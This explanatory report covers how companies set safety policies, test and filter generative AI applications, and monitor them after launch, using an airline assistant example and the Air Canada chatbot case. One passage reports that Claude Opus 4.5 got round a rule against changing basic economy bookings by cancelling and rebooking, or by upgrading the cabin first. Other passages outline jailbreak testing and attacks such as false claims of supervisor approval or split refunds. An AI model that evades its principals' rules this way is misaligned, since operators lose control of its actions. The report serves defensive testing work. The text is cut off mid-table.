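# Tools for governing generative AI applications: setting safety policies, testing against them and monitoring after launch

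## What the three stages are and what each is meant to catch

Generative AI models produce text, images or code in response to requests in ordinary language. Most companies that use these models rent access from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rather than training their own. They build applications on top of the models, such as customer service assistants or research tools, and are responsible to their own customers for the output. Commercial software now lets these companies write down what an application may and may not do, test it against those rules before release, and monitor it once people are using it. The rules make up the application's safety policy, though many of them concern money or legal exposure more than safety in the everyday sense. The early tools were adjustable filters for hate speech and similar content. In 2024, Google combined rules, tests and monitoring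 in one product, Checks. From late 2025, vendors began to enforce rules on what an application does through other software as well as on what it writes.

### Models, applications and agents

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that many left the boundary between a "model" and a "system" ambiguous. They propose defining a model as its architecture and trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

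An application is a system in this sense. Besides the model, it usually has a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation), company documents the model can consult, and perhaps some filters. The developer is the organisation that assembles and runs the application, and the model provider is the company that trained the model.

An agent is an application in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. The model itself only outputs a request, in a fixed format, that names a program, such as a payment system, and what it should do. This request is a tool call, and the software around the model executes it. Sun and colleagues give the example of a game-playing AI, in which the model assigns probabilities to the possible moves and the system makes the move. Developers can therefore add a check between the request and the action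 without changing the model. European law has no separate category for agents. In its guidance on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission notes that the term has no legal definition and that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system.

Model providers train their models to refuse a standard set of harmful requests. This training is the same for every customer, so it cannot include a rule that only one customer has. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a school whose assistant must not review or improve students' essays, a task that most models readily perform. The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, generated 300 such policies for businesses in 30 industries and sent six models requests that plainly asked for something a policy prohibited. When the models had not seen the policy, they clearly violated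 it in 9.6% to 19.0% of cases. With the policy in the system prompt, the range fell to 0.2%–3.9%. A content filter trained on violence, abuse and toxicity was nearly useless here, flagging at most 0.4% of any model's responses.

For a single direct request, telling the model the rules prevents most violations. It is much less effective against a persistent user. When Varshney and colleagues let an automated attacker try up to five strategies per rule, each over as many as seven turns of conversation, it got the models to break between 25.1% and 84.4% of the rules. The exact rates are of limited use now, because the scoring was imperfect and newer models have since replaced the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models tested. But newer training does not remove the underlying difficulty, since a provider still cannot train a model on a rule that the developer has not yet written.

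### An airline assistant, and a real airline's chatbot

Suppose an airline builds a support assistant on an outside provider's model. The assistant answers questions about fares and may issue refunds of up to $200, while larger refunds need staff approval. Its power to issue refunds makes it an agent rather than just a chatbot. It can give customers wrong information or pay refunds incorrectly, and the model provider doesn't know the fare rules or the $200 limit.

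Something close to the first kind of error happened to Air Canada. The facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims decision that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal issued on 14 February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. When Moffatt asked about bereavement fares, the site's chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not consider such requests after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within a week, and did not get it.

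Air Canada argued it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

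There is little basis for the common account of the case, in which a generative model invented a refund policy. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine National, reports a spokesperson's statement that the airline developed it before generative AI became available. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, raises the possibility that the chatbot picked scripted answers by keyword, in which case the fault may have been an outdated script. But Belanger's *Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot* recalls that the airline's chief information officer described it in March 2023 as an AI "experiment". The case is good evidence of who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes, at least before one small-claims tribunal, but it is a poor guide to how often generative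 models make them.

### The three stages

| Stage | Failures it should catch | Failures it cannot catch | In the airline assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the policy | Missing rules; rules that contradict each other | An application that ignores a clear rule | Nobody has decided whether the $200 limit applies per request or per booking |
| Testing before release | Violations that the developer can foresee | Requests that no tester thought of; anything that changes after release | The assistant promises a bereavement refund after travel |
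| Monitoring after launch | Unforeseen uses; changes in the model or data; attacks | Violations that its checks do not recognise; harm done before anyone reacts | The fare rules change and the assistant keeps giving the old ones |

Written rules have gaps that their writers do not see. Anthropic found some when it tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. The airline policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, but the model found two ways round this for customers in difficulty. It either cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification", or upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, and then changed the flight. Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, and the behaviour stopped. The $200 refund limit has a similar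 weakness. A customer who wants $380 back could ask for $190 twice, and an assistant could grant both requests without breaking the rule as written.

In Anthropic's case, a fault in the policy became clear only through testing, so the stages do not simply run in order. A team that blames the model for every failed test will try to correct the model even when the policy needs rewriting.

Much of the testing before release is adversarial: testers try to make the application break its policy before real users do. Public test sets help little because, as Google warns in its guidance for developers, capable models can score close to 99% on them. Google advises developers to build their own sets covering every policy in every use of the product. It separates explicit attacks, which ask outright for something prohibited, from implicit ones, which look harmless. For the airline assistant, an explicit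 attack would be a demand for $500 without approval. An implicit attack, which is harder to catch, would be a customer mentioning in passing that a supervisor has already agreed to the $500.

Testing one rule at a time can also understate an application's error rate. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, examined 1,000 labelled cases from chatbots in real use and found that 47.6% involved more than one company policy. They then wrote 900 requests for 30 simulated companies, each touching at least two rules, and tested nine models available in the first half of 2026. The models handled 33.1% of the requests wrongly. The researchers also tested five of the models on the same rules separately and found error rates of only 2.4% to 4.2%. Seven of the nine models did worst when the application had to establish something before helping. The airline assistant would face this kind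 of request if a customer asked for a $150 refund, which it may issue only after confirming the customer's identity.

Even thorough tests cover the application only as it was on the day of the test. Manning's book chapter *The Six Level GenAI Governance Framework* lists what changes afterwards: the vendor updates the model, someone edits the prompts or connects a new tool, and users behave in unexpected ways. Monitoring practice is still unsettled. The US standards institute, NIST (2026), held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after deployment and reported repeated calls for more guidance. Without monitoring, a developer learns of failures from complaints. In February 2023, almost three months after the chatbot's reply, Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot of it. A representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline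 could update the chatbot.

### Preventing, measuring and proving

Developers buy these tools for different purposes, and a tool that serves one purpose may be no use for another. Developers use guardrails to prevent violations. These are checks outside the model that inspect an input, an output or an action while the application runs. For example, a guardrail might hold every refund above $200 until a staff member approves it. This prevents unapproved large refunds, as long as no payment can bypass the guardrail, but it doesn't measure how often the assistant misstates the fare rules. To measure that, the developer might have an LLM judge, a language model instructed to decide whether a response meets a stated criterion, score a sample of last week's conversations. Scoring those conversations doesn't help the customers who already got wrong answers.

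To prove to others that controls exist, a developer needs records of which version it tested, on what, with what result, and who accepted the remaining problems. The proof also requires some independence. Google recommends that a group outside the development team run separate "assurance" evaluations, with strict control of the test data, and share only broad findings with the team, because a team that sees the test questions can end up fitting its system to them. A written policy is weak proof that controls work. The Manning chapter describes a bank that strictly prohibited unapproved software while its employees put Social Security numbers through unauthorised tools, and a chatbot for Gap whose abuse detection was not properly configured.

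It is unclear how much such records would help in court. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer whom National interviewed about the Air Canada case, wondered whether following established standards would protect a company from a finding of negligence, a question Air Canada did not test.

### The basic measures

Every check makes mistakes in two directions, and four counts are enough to describe them. Liu and colleagues had people label 200 chatbot responses as correct or wrong and compared the labels with the verdicts of their LLM judge. The rates they report correspond to these counts:

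| | People labelled the response wrong | People labelled it correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 80 | 4 |
| Judge passed it | 35 | 81 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real violations that the check flags: 80 of 115, or 69.6%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it wrongly flags: 4 of 85, or 4.7%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80 of 84, or 95.2%. A check can have high precision and still miss most violations. When Liu and colleagues gave the same judge the company's full set of policies instead of a short note on what each answer should include and avoid, precision fell only slightly, to 93.8%, but the detection rate fell to 26.1%.

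Precision also depends on how common violations are, and in this sample more than half of the responses were wrong. Suppose the airline ran an equally accurate judge over 10,000 conversations, of which 100 contained a violation. The judge would correctly flag about 70 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 466 of the other 9,900. Precision would drop to 13%, and staff would have to open roughly eight flagged conversations to find one real violation. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what share of the test cases were violations.

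The judge's mistakes affect any violation rate it produces. Liu and colleagues consider their 33.1% conservative because the judge misses more violations than it falsely flags. If its error rates in the audit held across the whole test, the true rate would be nearer 44%, though 200 responses is a small sample for this correction.

Over-refusal means declining or blocking a request that the policy allows. It overlaps with false positives. If a guardrail wrongly flags a permitted $80 refund, that is an over-refusal if the guardrail blocks the refund, but not if it only logs the case for a reviewer to spend a minute checking. The model can also refuse the refund without any guardrail being involved. A test made up only of prohibited requests will not reveal over-refusal, because an assistant that refused every request would pass. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a response as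 wrong if it leaves out something the customer should have received or includes something prohibited.

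## Up to 2023: harm filters become settings that developers can adjust

The filters developers now use with language models began as tools for moderating what people wrote. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API, a free service that helped websites deal with abusive comments. A website's software sent it a comment and received a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive people out of a discussion. It also gave separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

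Perspective only supplied the score, and the website's operators decided what to do with it. The guide *Discourse Google Perspective API*, written for forum owners, describes two separate thresholds. The forum software flagged a post if it scored above one, and asked the user to reconsider before submitting if it scored above the other.

Companies that trained language models also needed to measure offensive text, and Perspective was available. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and remove harmful training data. Perspective was not ideal for this because it scored short texts in isolation, without information about who was speaking to whom. Jigsaw also found in early tests that it rated the sentence "I am a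 gay man" as toxic. The service closes on 31 December 2026, partly because of lower demand for a standalone tool, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

On 10 August 2022, OpenAI announced the Moderation endpoint, a filter built specifically for text going into and coming out of language models (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). It was free, but only for content generated through OpenAI's API. It covered sexual content and self-harm as well as hate and violence, and had subcategories for the worst cases, such as hate that threatens violence.

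The classifier also learned from real use, but violations were so rare that this was difficult. The researchers' technical paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), reports self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts. They therefore used the current version of the classifier to select likely violations and uncertain cases for people to label. About 40% of the selected texts contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random.

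OpenAI's new classifier and Jigsaw's Perspective each did better on their own company's test data. Markov and colleagues compared them using a measure that combines precision and detection rate across all possible thresholds, where 1 is a perfect score. On hateful content in OpenAI's data, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.80 and Perspective 0.69. On toxic comments in Jigsaw's data, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's classifier 0.93, though the two companies' categories matched only approximately. A filter tends to look best on examples labelled according to its own definitions, so a vendor's test results are a poor guide to how well the filter fits another company's policy.

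In 2023 the threshold became a setting that developers could adjust. On 23 May Microsoft released a preview of Azure AI Content Safety, which rated the severity of content in four categories and let customers set a threshold for each. Customers could also add blocklists of their own forbidden words. Google's PaLM API, the predecessor of its Gemini API, let developers adjust six categories, including medical content, but Google kept a block on core harms such as child abuse that nobody could switch off. Later that year Microsoft made its filter a separate product, which customers could also use with other companies' models. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* explains that customers would want different settings because a gaming platform will probably accept violent language that a classroom tool should block. South Australia's education department used the filter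 in a trial of a school chatbot with nearly 1,500 students.

### From a category to a decision

All these products work in much the same way. The vendor fixes a list of harm categories and trains a classifier on labelled examples of each. The classifier gives each new text a score or level in every category. Software compares each result with a threshold, and the outcome determines what the application does next.

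In *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, Zarfati (2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins in English, ends in French and tells someone to twist a man's arm and punch him until he loses consciousness. On a scale from 0 to 6, the classifier scores the sentence 0 for hate, sexual content and self-harm, and 4 (medium) for violence. The customer in the example has set the violence threshold to low, so the sentence fails the check. It would have passed if a game developer had set the threshold to high.

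Microsoft's levels describe how severe the content is, while other filters estimate the probability that it belongs in a harm category. Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, although many people would find the second more severe. A filter that uses only probability can therefore block a mild sentence and allow a more severe one.

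Google's cloud platform offers both scores. In a sample result in Google's *Safety and content filters*, a response scores 0.95 (high) for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 (medium) for its severity. With the default method, the filter blocks a response if either score reaches the threshold. Even the most lenient blocking threshold would block this response, because it requires a high score and the probability is high.

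A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such texts are violations. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a set in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than on most websites. Vendors also change their classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the model without publishing a list of changes. A website with a fixed threshold could have started letting through far more comments without anyone changing its settings. OpenAI now warns developers that rules based on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. Google, by contrast, does not update the adjustable filter for a model version it has already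 released.

Once a text exceeds the threshold, the application can log it, block it or replace it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers the first two as settings called "Detect (no action)" and "Block", as its *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes. Developers usually have to handle replacement themselves, because a blocked request to Microsoft's or Google's service may return only an error code. Most chatbots then show a scripted apology. OpenAI's endpoint returns scores, and the developer decides whether to hide the text, send it to a reviewer or act against the user's account.

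### What happens when the threshold moves

Suppose the airline's support assistant receives 10,000 messages in a week, and 50 of them threaten staff. A violence filter scores each message, and the assistant refuses to answer any that score above the threshold. Some ordinary messages, such as "this delay is killing me" or a question about packing a hunting knife, also score fairly high. The numbers below are invented.

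| Threshold | Threats blocked | Threats missed | Legitimate messages blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 48 | 2 | 400 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 15 more threats and blocks 50 more legitimate messages, or about three for each extra threat stopped. Lowering it further to 0.2 stops only eight more threats and blocks another 340 legitimate messages, or more than 40 for each. All three rows use the same classifier, and only a better one could reduce both kinds of error at once.

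The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the airline misses a threat, the assistant may just give an abusive customer a polite answer, so 0.8 could be sensible. The developer of a homework helper for teenagers might accept many more wrong blocks to keep out instructions for self-harm. The airline could also use two thresholds, blocking messages above 0.8 and sending those between 0.2 and 0.8 to staff while the assistant answers as usual. Staff would then read 413 messages, 23 of them real threats.

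A strict setting can also block requests for help from the people it is meant to protect. Microsoft publishes a sample text for every severity level. The sample for low-severity self-harm is a request for advice from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide. The strictest setting would block it.

### Inputs, outputs and streamed text

An input filter checks the user's message and can stop an attack before the model responds. An output filter checks the model's answer, whatever the prompt. The two need different standards, as Meta's researchers argued when they released Llama Guard in December 2023. In an example from their paper, *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is acceptable, but the answer falls under criminal planning. According to the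 paper, the Perspective, OpenAI and Azure tools of the time did not distinguish between the risks posed by users and those posed by the assistant. Llama Guard, itself a small language model, was instructed to assess one or the other.

An output filter can also flag a good answer. OpenAI notes that its classifier may flag a refusal that discusses the harmful content it declines to provide.

Most applications that filter seriously check both the user's message and the model's response. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *NeMo Guardrails*, using NVIDIA's open-source toolkit of the same name, which sits between the user and the model. One check asks a language model to vet the user's message, and a second asks it to vet the response. On an equal mix of harmful and helpful requests, GPT-3.5 with both checks blocked close to 99% of the harmful ones and 2% of the helpful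 ones. Without the checks, it already refused 93% of the harmful requests. These figures are for 2023 models, but the finding that two checks work better than one fits the way vendors now sell filters. Microsoft and AWS both let developers set filters for inputs and outputs separately. The airline could therefore tolerate angry language from customers and still hold its assistant to a stricter standard.

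Streaming makes output filtering harder. A language model produces its answer a few characters at a time, and many applications display the text as it arrives so that users don't have to wait. A filter that checks an unfinished answer has to classify it without the rest of the text. Markov and colleagues give an example of an acceptable sentence which warns that threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail. A filter that checked only the first five words, "Threatening to kill all immigrants", could reasonably flag it. A filter can also miss harmful content, because an answer can start harmlessly and turn harmful after the user has read half of it.

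Microsoft gives developers two ways to filter text as it is generated. By default, its service holds text in a buffer and filters it before releasing or blocking it. This keeps flagged text off the screen but causes delays. The asynchronous option shows text immediately while the filter runs, so the application must be able to remove flagged text that the user may already have read. Microsoft recommends the buffer for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal programming tools. OpenAI returns its scores only once the whole response is complete, so a developer who wants to act on them before the user sees anything cannot display the response as it is generated.

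### Rules that no harm category covers

None of these settings would have prevented the airline assistant's most likely mistakes. If it wrongly tells a customer that a bereavement refund is available after travel, the sentence contains no hate, sex or violence. It will score close to zero in every category, and no threshold will separate it from a correct answer. The answer is wrong because it contradicts the airline's fare policy, which the classifier doesn't have. To enforce the $200 refund limit, a check would need the refund amount and perhaps the customer's earlier refunds. OpenAI's endpoint does score the contents of tool calls that appear in a conversation, but a request to pay out $380 doesn't fall under harassment, self-harm or any of its other categories.

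Two tools from 2023 partly solved this. NeMo Guardrails let developers write their own rules in Colang, a small programming language for conversations. For each kind of request, the developer writes a short description of its meaning and the steps to follow. A language model then describes each incoming message in the same style. If its description matches one of the developer's, the software follows the steps, which can include running ordinary program code. The airline could write a rule for bereavement refunds that looks up the travel date and gives a fixed reply if the trip is over.

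This can express a real business rule, but it depends on a language model recognising the request. If a customer's wording doesn't match any of the descriptions, the model determines what happens next. The developer also has to anticipate each topic. Rebedea and colleagues advised against relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

Llama Guard let developers change the list of categories itself. Its six default categories and their definitions were included in the model's input with each conversation, so a developer could rewrite them without retraining the model. To train the model to follow the list it was given, Inan and colleagues took some of the violating examples, deleted the violated categories from the list, and changed the correct answer to "safe". They then tested it on OpenAI's test data with OpenAI's categories. By the same kind of measure that Markov and colleagues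 used, it scored 0.847, close to the 0.856 of OpenAI's own filter, and reached 0.872 when given a few examples of each category.

That is good evidence that one model could switch between lists of similar harms, but much weaker evidence that it could apply a refund policy, since both lists covered harms such as hate, sexual content and violence.

Developers still use fixed categories, partly because they require little work. The airline doesn't have to define hate speech, collect examples of it or train a classifier. The filters are also cheap. OpenAI's is free, and Microsoft's cost $0.75 per 1,000 text records at launch. They also cover content that hardly any company wants in its customer service. The filter allowed South Australia's schools to start their trial quickly, and the department's digital architect, Simon Chapman, called it "a must-have". The airline needs a check on refunds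 as well as a general filter, because the two deal with different failures.

### The defaults in 2026

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all still offer filters with fixed harm categories, but a new application gets very different protection from each.

| Service | Adjustable harm categories | What the level measures | Default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm | Severity | Medium, for inputs and outputs |
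| Amazon, Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct | Confidence that the content is harmful | Medium, for inputs and outputs, with the console's default settings |
| Google, Gemini API | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous content | Probability | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models |

The Amazon defaults come from *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, documentation by Turbot, which sells tools for managing cloud accounts. All three services also have a filter for prompts that try to bypass the safeguards. Microsoft turns it on by default, and Amazon's console sets it to high.

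Google justifies its choice by citing the "inherent safety" of its newer models, which it considers sufficient for most uses. Its built-in protections against the most serious harms stay on regardless. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among these harms. But a team that moves an application from Microsoft's service to Google's without changing any settings would lose its filters for hate and harassment, and would depend on the model's own training to prevent such content.

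The names of the settings also cause mistakes. Amazon's "high" is the strictest filter strength, and it blocks even content that the classifier considers harmful with only low confidence, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Google's "block only high" is the most lenient threshold short of turning the filter off. Google's cloud documentation gives the default as "off" for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but a list of values for one request format still marks "block medium and above" as the default. Developers can avoid these problems by setting every threshold explicitly and sending a few test messages to check that the filter responds.

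## 2024: rules, tests and monitoring are joined in one product

A filter handles one message at a time, so developers can't use it alone to learn how often an application breaks its rules under attack, or whether a change to the system prompt made things worse. To find out by hand, they have to write hostile prompts and read every reply. In 2024 Microsoft and Google both automated this work and offered it alongside their filters. Microsoft's tests came first, and customers could use them immediately. Google's Checks was more closely integrated, applying the same policies to tests and live traffic, but most developers still could not get it in 2026.

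### Microsoft's simulated attackers

*Introducing AI-assisted Risk and Safety evaluations in Azure AI Foundry* (Minsoo, 2024) announced a public preview of Microsoft's automated safety tests on 28 March 2024. The same day, Microsoft announced a filter for prompts that attack the application and a monitoring view that shows which inputs, outputs and users triggered its filters. Customers could therefore test, filter and monitor on one platform, though each function had its own settings.

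The method came from a Microsoft research paper. Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI*, start with templates that experts write for each kind of harm. A template describes a user and leaves gaps for details such as the topic. One language model plays that user and holds a conversation with the application. A second model then reads the conversation, together with the experts' definitions and examples, and rates how severe the application's answers are. The result is a defect rate:

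defect rate = conversations rated above the threshold ÷ all conversations tested

Microsoft now rates severity from 0 to 7 and sets the default threshold at 3, so a rating of 4 or more counts as a defect. If the airline tested its assistant in 200 simulated conversations, and five were rated 4 for violence and the rest lower, the defect rate for violence would be 2.5%. With a threshold of 4, it would be zero. Two defect rates are comparable only if the threshold, the prompts and the grader are the same.

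To test for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model ignore its rules, the tool runs each test twice, adding a known jailbreak to the first message in the second run. Minsoo defines the jailbreak defect rate as the share of cases in which the answer became more severe in the second run. An application that gave equally harmful answers both times would score zero on this measure, so a developer also needs the ordinary defect rate.

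Fox (2025) published a full run of the tool on an open-source application that answers questions from stored documents. The tool took about 45 minutes to put 200 hostile questions to the application and grade the answers. Every answer was rated "low" or "very low" in all four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), but many were just notices that the question had violated Microsoft's content filter. The run is a fair test of what users would see, but it gives little evidence of what the model would do if the filter missed something.

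Fox also used the tool to compare two models in a second application, which recommends products. With an OpenAI model hosted by Microsoft, all the answers were again rated low or very low. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model run locally, 97.5% of answers were rated low or very low for hate and 99% for violence. In the failed cases, the application replied that it didn't know, then recommended matching products anyway, which could look like approval of a hateful question. Fox learned this by reading the answers. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was writing hateful text.

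Both the attacker and the grader are versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Microsoft's documentation still described them that way in 2026. There is little evidence that the grading is accurate. Magooda and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with people's on 266 answers, using a five-point scale for how well each answer followed from the documents supplied. The ratings matched exactly in 60% of cases and came within two points in 93.6%. Ratings picked at random would come within two points of each other 76% of the time, so the second figure is weak evidence of accuracy.

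Microsoft compared its grader's ratings with people's on 500 English texts in each harm category. It reports that they approximately agreed at high rates on sexual content and self-harm and at lower rates on violence and hate, but gives no numbers. The people and the grader also used different versions of the guidelines. Microsoft warns that the grader may rate severely violent content as "low" or "very low". The hate tests cover some groups defined by gender, race, ethnicity and nationality, but none defined by disability, sexuality or religion. Microsoft advises customers to have people review the results and to keep doing manual adversarial testing.

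### Google Checks

Checks began in 2022 in Google's in-house incubator as a tool that scanned mobile apps for privacy problems. The privacy product became available to all Android and iOS developers in May 2024 (Hurley and Castelly, 2024, *The power of Checks is now available to all Android and iOS*). By October, Google was describing a second product, Checks AI Safety, for applications built on generative models.

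The developer first chooses policies and sets a threshold for each. Checks then writes adversarial prompts, tests the application with them, and reports which prompts and policies need a closer look. After launch, the Guardrails API scores inputs and outputs against the same kinds of policy. Google's *Simplify AI safety with Checks* also promises real-time reports that teams across a company can share.

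There are eight policies. Google's *Guardrails API*, the guide for developers, shows a sample response with a score for each:

| Policy | What it covers | Sample score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | Help with harmful goods, services or activities | 0.764 | Violation |
| Personal information | Asking for or revealing someone's sensitive data | 0.0009 | Pass |
| Harassment | Malicious, intimidating, bullying or abusive content about a person | 0.430 | Pass |
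| Sexually explicit | Sexually explicit content | 0.197 | Pass |
| Hate speech | Content generally accepted as hate speech | 0.45 | Pass |
| Medical information | Harmful medical advice or guidance | 0.05 | Pass |
| Violence and gore | Realistic descriptions of violence or gore | 0.964 | Violation |
| Obscenity and profanity | Vulgar, profane or offensive language | 0.876 | Violation |

A request contains the text, its language and the list of policies to apply. It can also include the user's original prompt, so that the classifier judges an answer in context. The sample request sets a threshold of 0.5 for harassment, and the score of 0.430 passes. It sets no threshold for dangerous content, so the default applies. That default is 0.5, according to the documentation for Genkit, Google's open-source toolkit for building AI applications, so the score of 0.764 fails.

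These scores only illustrate the format, because the text in the sample request is from a cake recipe ("Mix, bake, cool, frost, and enjoy"), which a working classifier would not score at 0.964 for violence and gore. The guide does not give a detection rate or a false-positive rate for any of the eight policies, so a developer would have to measure both on examples from the application.

Google advertises customer-defined safeguards on its product page, but the API guide lists only the eight ready-made policies, so the airline could not enter its $200 refund limit. The personal information policy might even interfere with the assistant's work, since the assistant may have to ask for a passport number to find a booking. The airline would probably set a high threshold for that policy or leave it out.

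The guide includes code for logging violations and for blocking them. The blocking version checks the user's message, then the model's answer, and replaces whichever fails the check with an apology. If the checking service goes down, the version written in the Go programming language counts the error as no violation and lets the message through unchecked. The Python version has no error handling and would stop. Before copying either one, a developer should decide whether the assistant should keep running without the filter during an outage.

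The Go project was an early user. In December 2024, *set up Guardrails API to check LLM inputs/outputs* (tatianab, 2024) tracked the work of adding the API to one of the project's bots. The code could check all inputs to and outputs from the bot's language model when the bot generated overviews, but the team left enforcement off by default.

Few other developers could use the product. In 2026 Google's guide still described the API as an alpha version in private preview, with access by request, and the product page still invited visitors to join a waitlist. *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released a newer check on agents' actions in November 2026, in preview on its Gemini platform. Checks AI Safety is therefore useful mainly as an early example of combining rules, tests and monitoring in one product. There is little public evidence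 of how well it works.

### Google Play's rules

Google had more influence on ordinary developers through its app store. According to 9to5Google (2023), Google Play announced its first separate policy on generative AI in October 2023, to take effect early the next year. Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires apps to prevent their models from producing content that the store already restricts, such as material that exploits children. Apps must also let users report offensive output without leaving the app, and developers should use those reports to improve their filters.

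The policy covers chatbots that are a central feature of an app, and apps that generate images or recordings of real people. Google exempts apps that only summarise documents or that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as suggesting email drafts. An airline's app could be covered or exempt, depending on whether Google considered the support assistant a central feature or an addition to a booking tool.

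In June 2024 Google Play issued guidance on how to comply, recommending that developers document their tests (9to5Google, *Google Play recommends devs document their gen AI app testing*, 2024). The store had also begun using language models in its own reviews to flag possible hate speech or sexual content in submitted apps for staff to examine (Google, 2024).

The demands have since become more specific for one kind of abuse, sexual images of real people made without their consent. Aquino (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, tells developers to keep records of the safety prompts they tried, including proof that the underlying model rejects requests to undress someone in a photo. Reviewers must be able to access paid AI features. Google also tests apps repeatedly after release, and Aquino warns developers not to rely only on the model's own filters. One suggested test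 prompt asks the model to picture a beach scene "where clothes have vanished", a phrase with no explicit word for a filter to catch.

These rules give developers a commercial reason to test their apps and keep records, because an app without tests and records risks delays in review. The rules cover offensive, exploitative and deceptive content, so the store would be unlikely to investigate an assistant that told honest customers the wrong refund deadline, as Air Canada's chatbot did.

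### Where the test prompts come from

The quickest source is a public collection. Microsoft uses one, HarmBench, to rank models by attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer. Microsoft cautions that no single public benchmark covers all of model safety and that most have drawbacks. Capable models get near-perfect scores on many benchmarks, and others measure something different from the risk the developer has in mind.

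A developer can also write its own prompts. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* recommends starting with a few dozen handwritten examples per category and using software to produce variations on them. The examples should resemble real use of the product. Extremely toxic language makes a poor test because safety features detect it easily. For the airline, a good harassment test might be a passenger who politely asks for help wording a complaint that will get a named gate agent fired. The variations should differ in length, vocabulary, topic and how they ask the question, because near-identical prompts all test the same thing.

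Microsoft's simulator fills in templates automatically, producing hundreds of prompts in minutes, but only for prewritten scenarios.

The failure rate on hostile test prompts is not the failure rate in ordinary use, however the developer gets the prompts. Suppose the airline's assistant fails on 4% of hostile prompts, and 50 of its 10,000 messages a week are hostile. Those messages would cause about two failures a week, or 0.02% of all messages. Failures with polite customers would add to that total, and the hostile test would not have measured them.

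### What a clean test proves

Suppose the assistant passes every one of 300 tests. It may still fail sometimes, because an application with a low failure rate can easily get through 300 tests by luck. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times:

| True failure rate | Chance of 300 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
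| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

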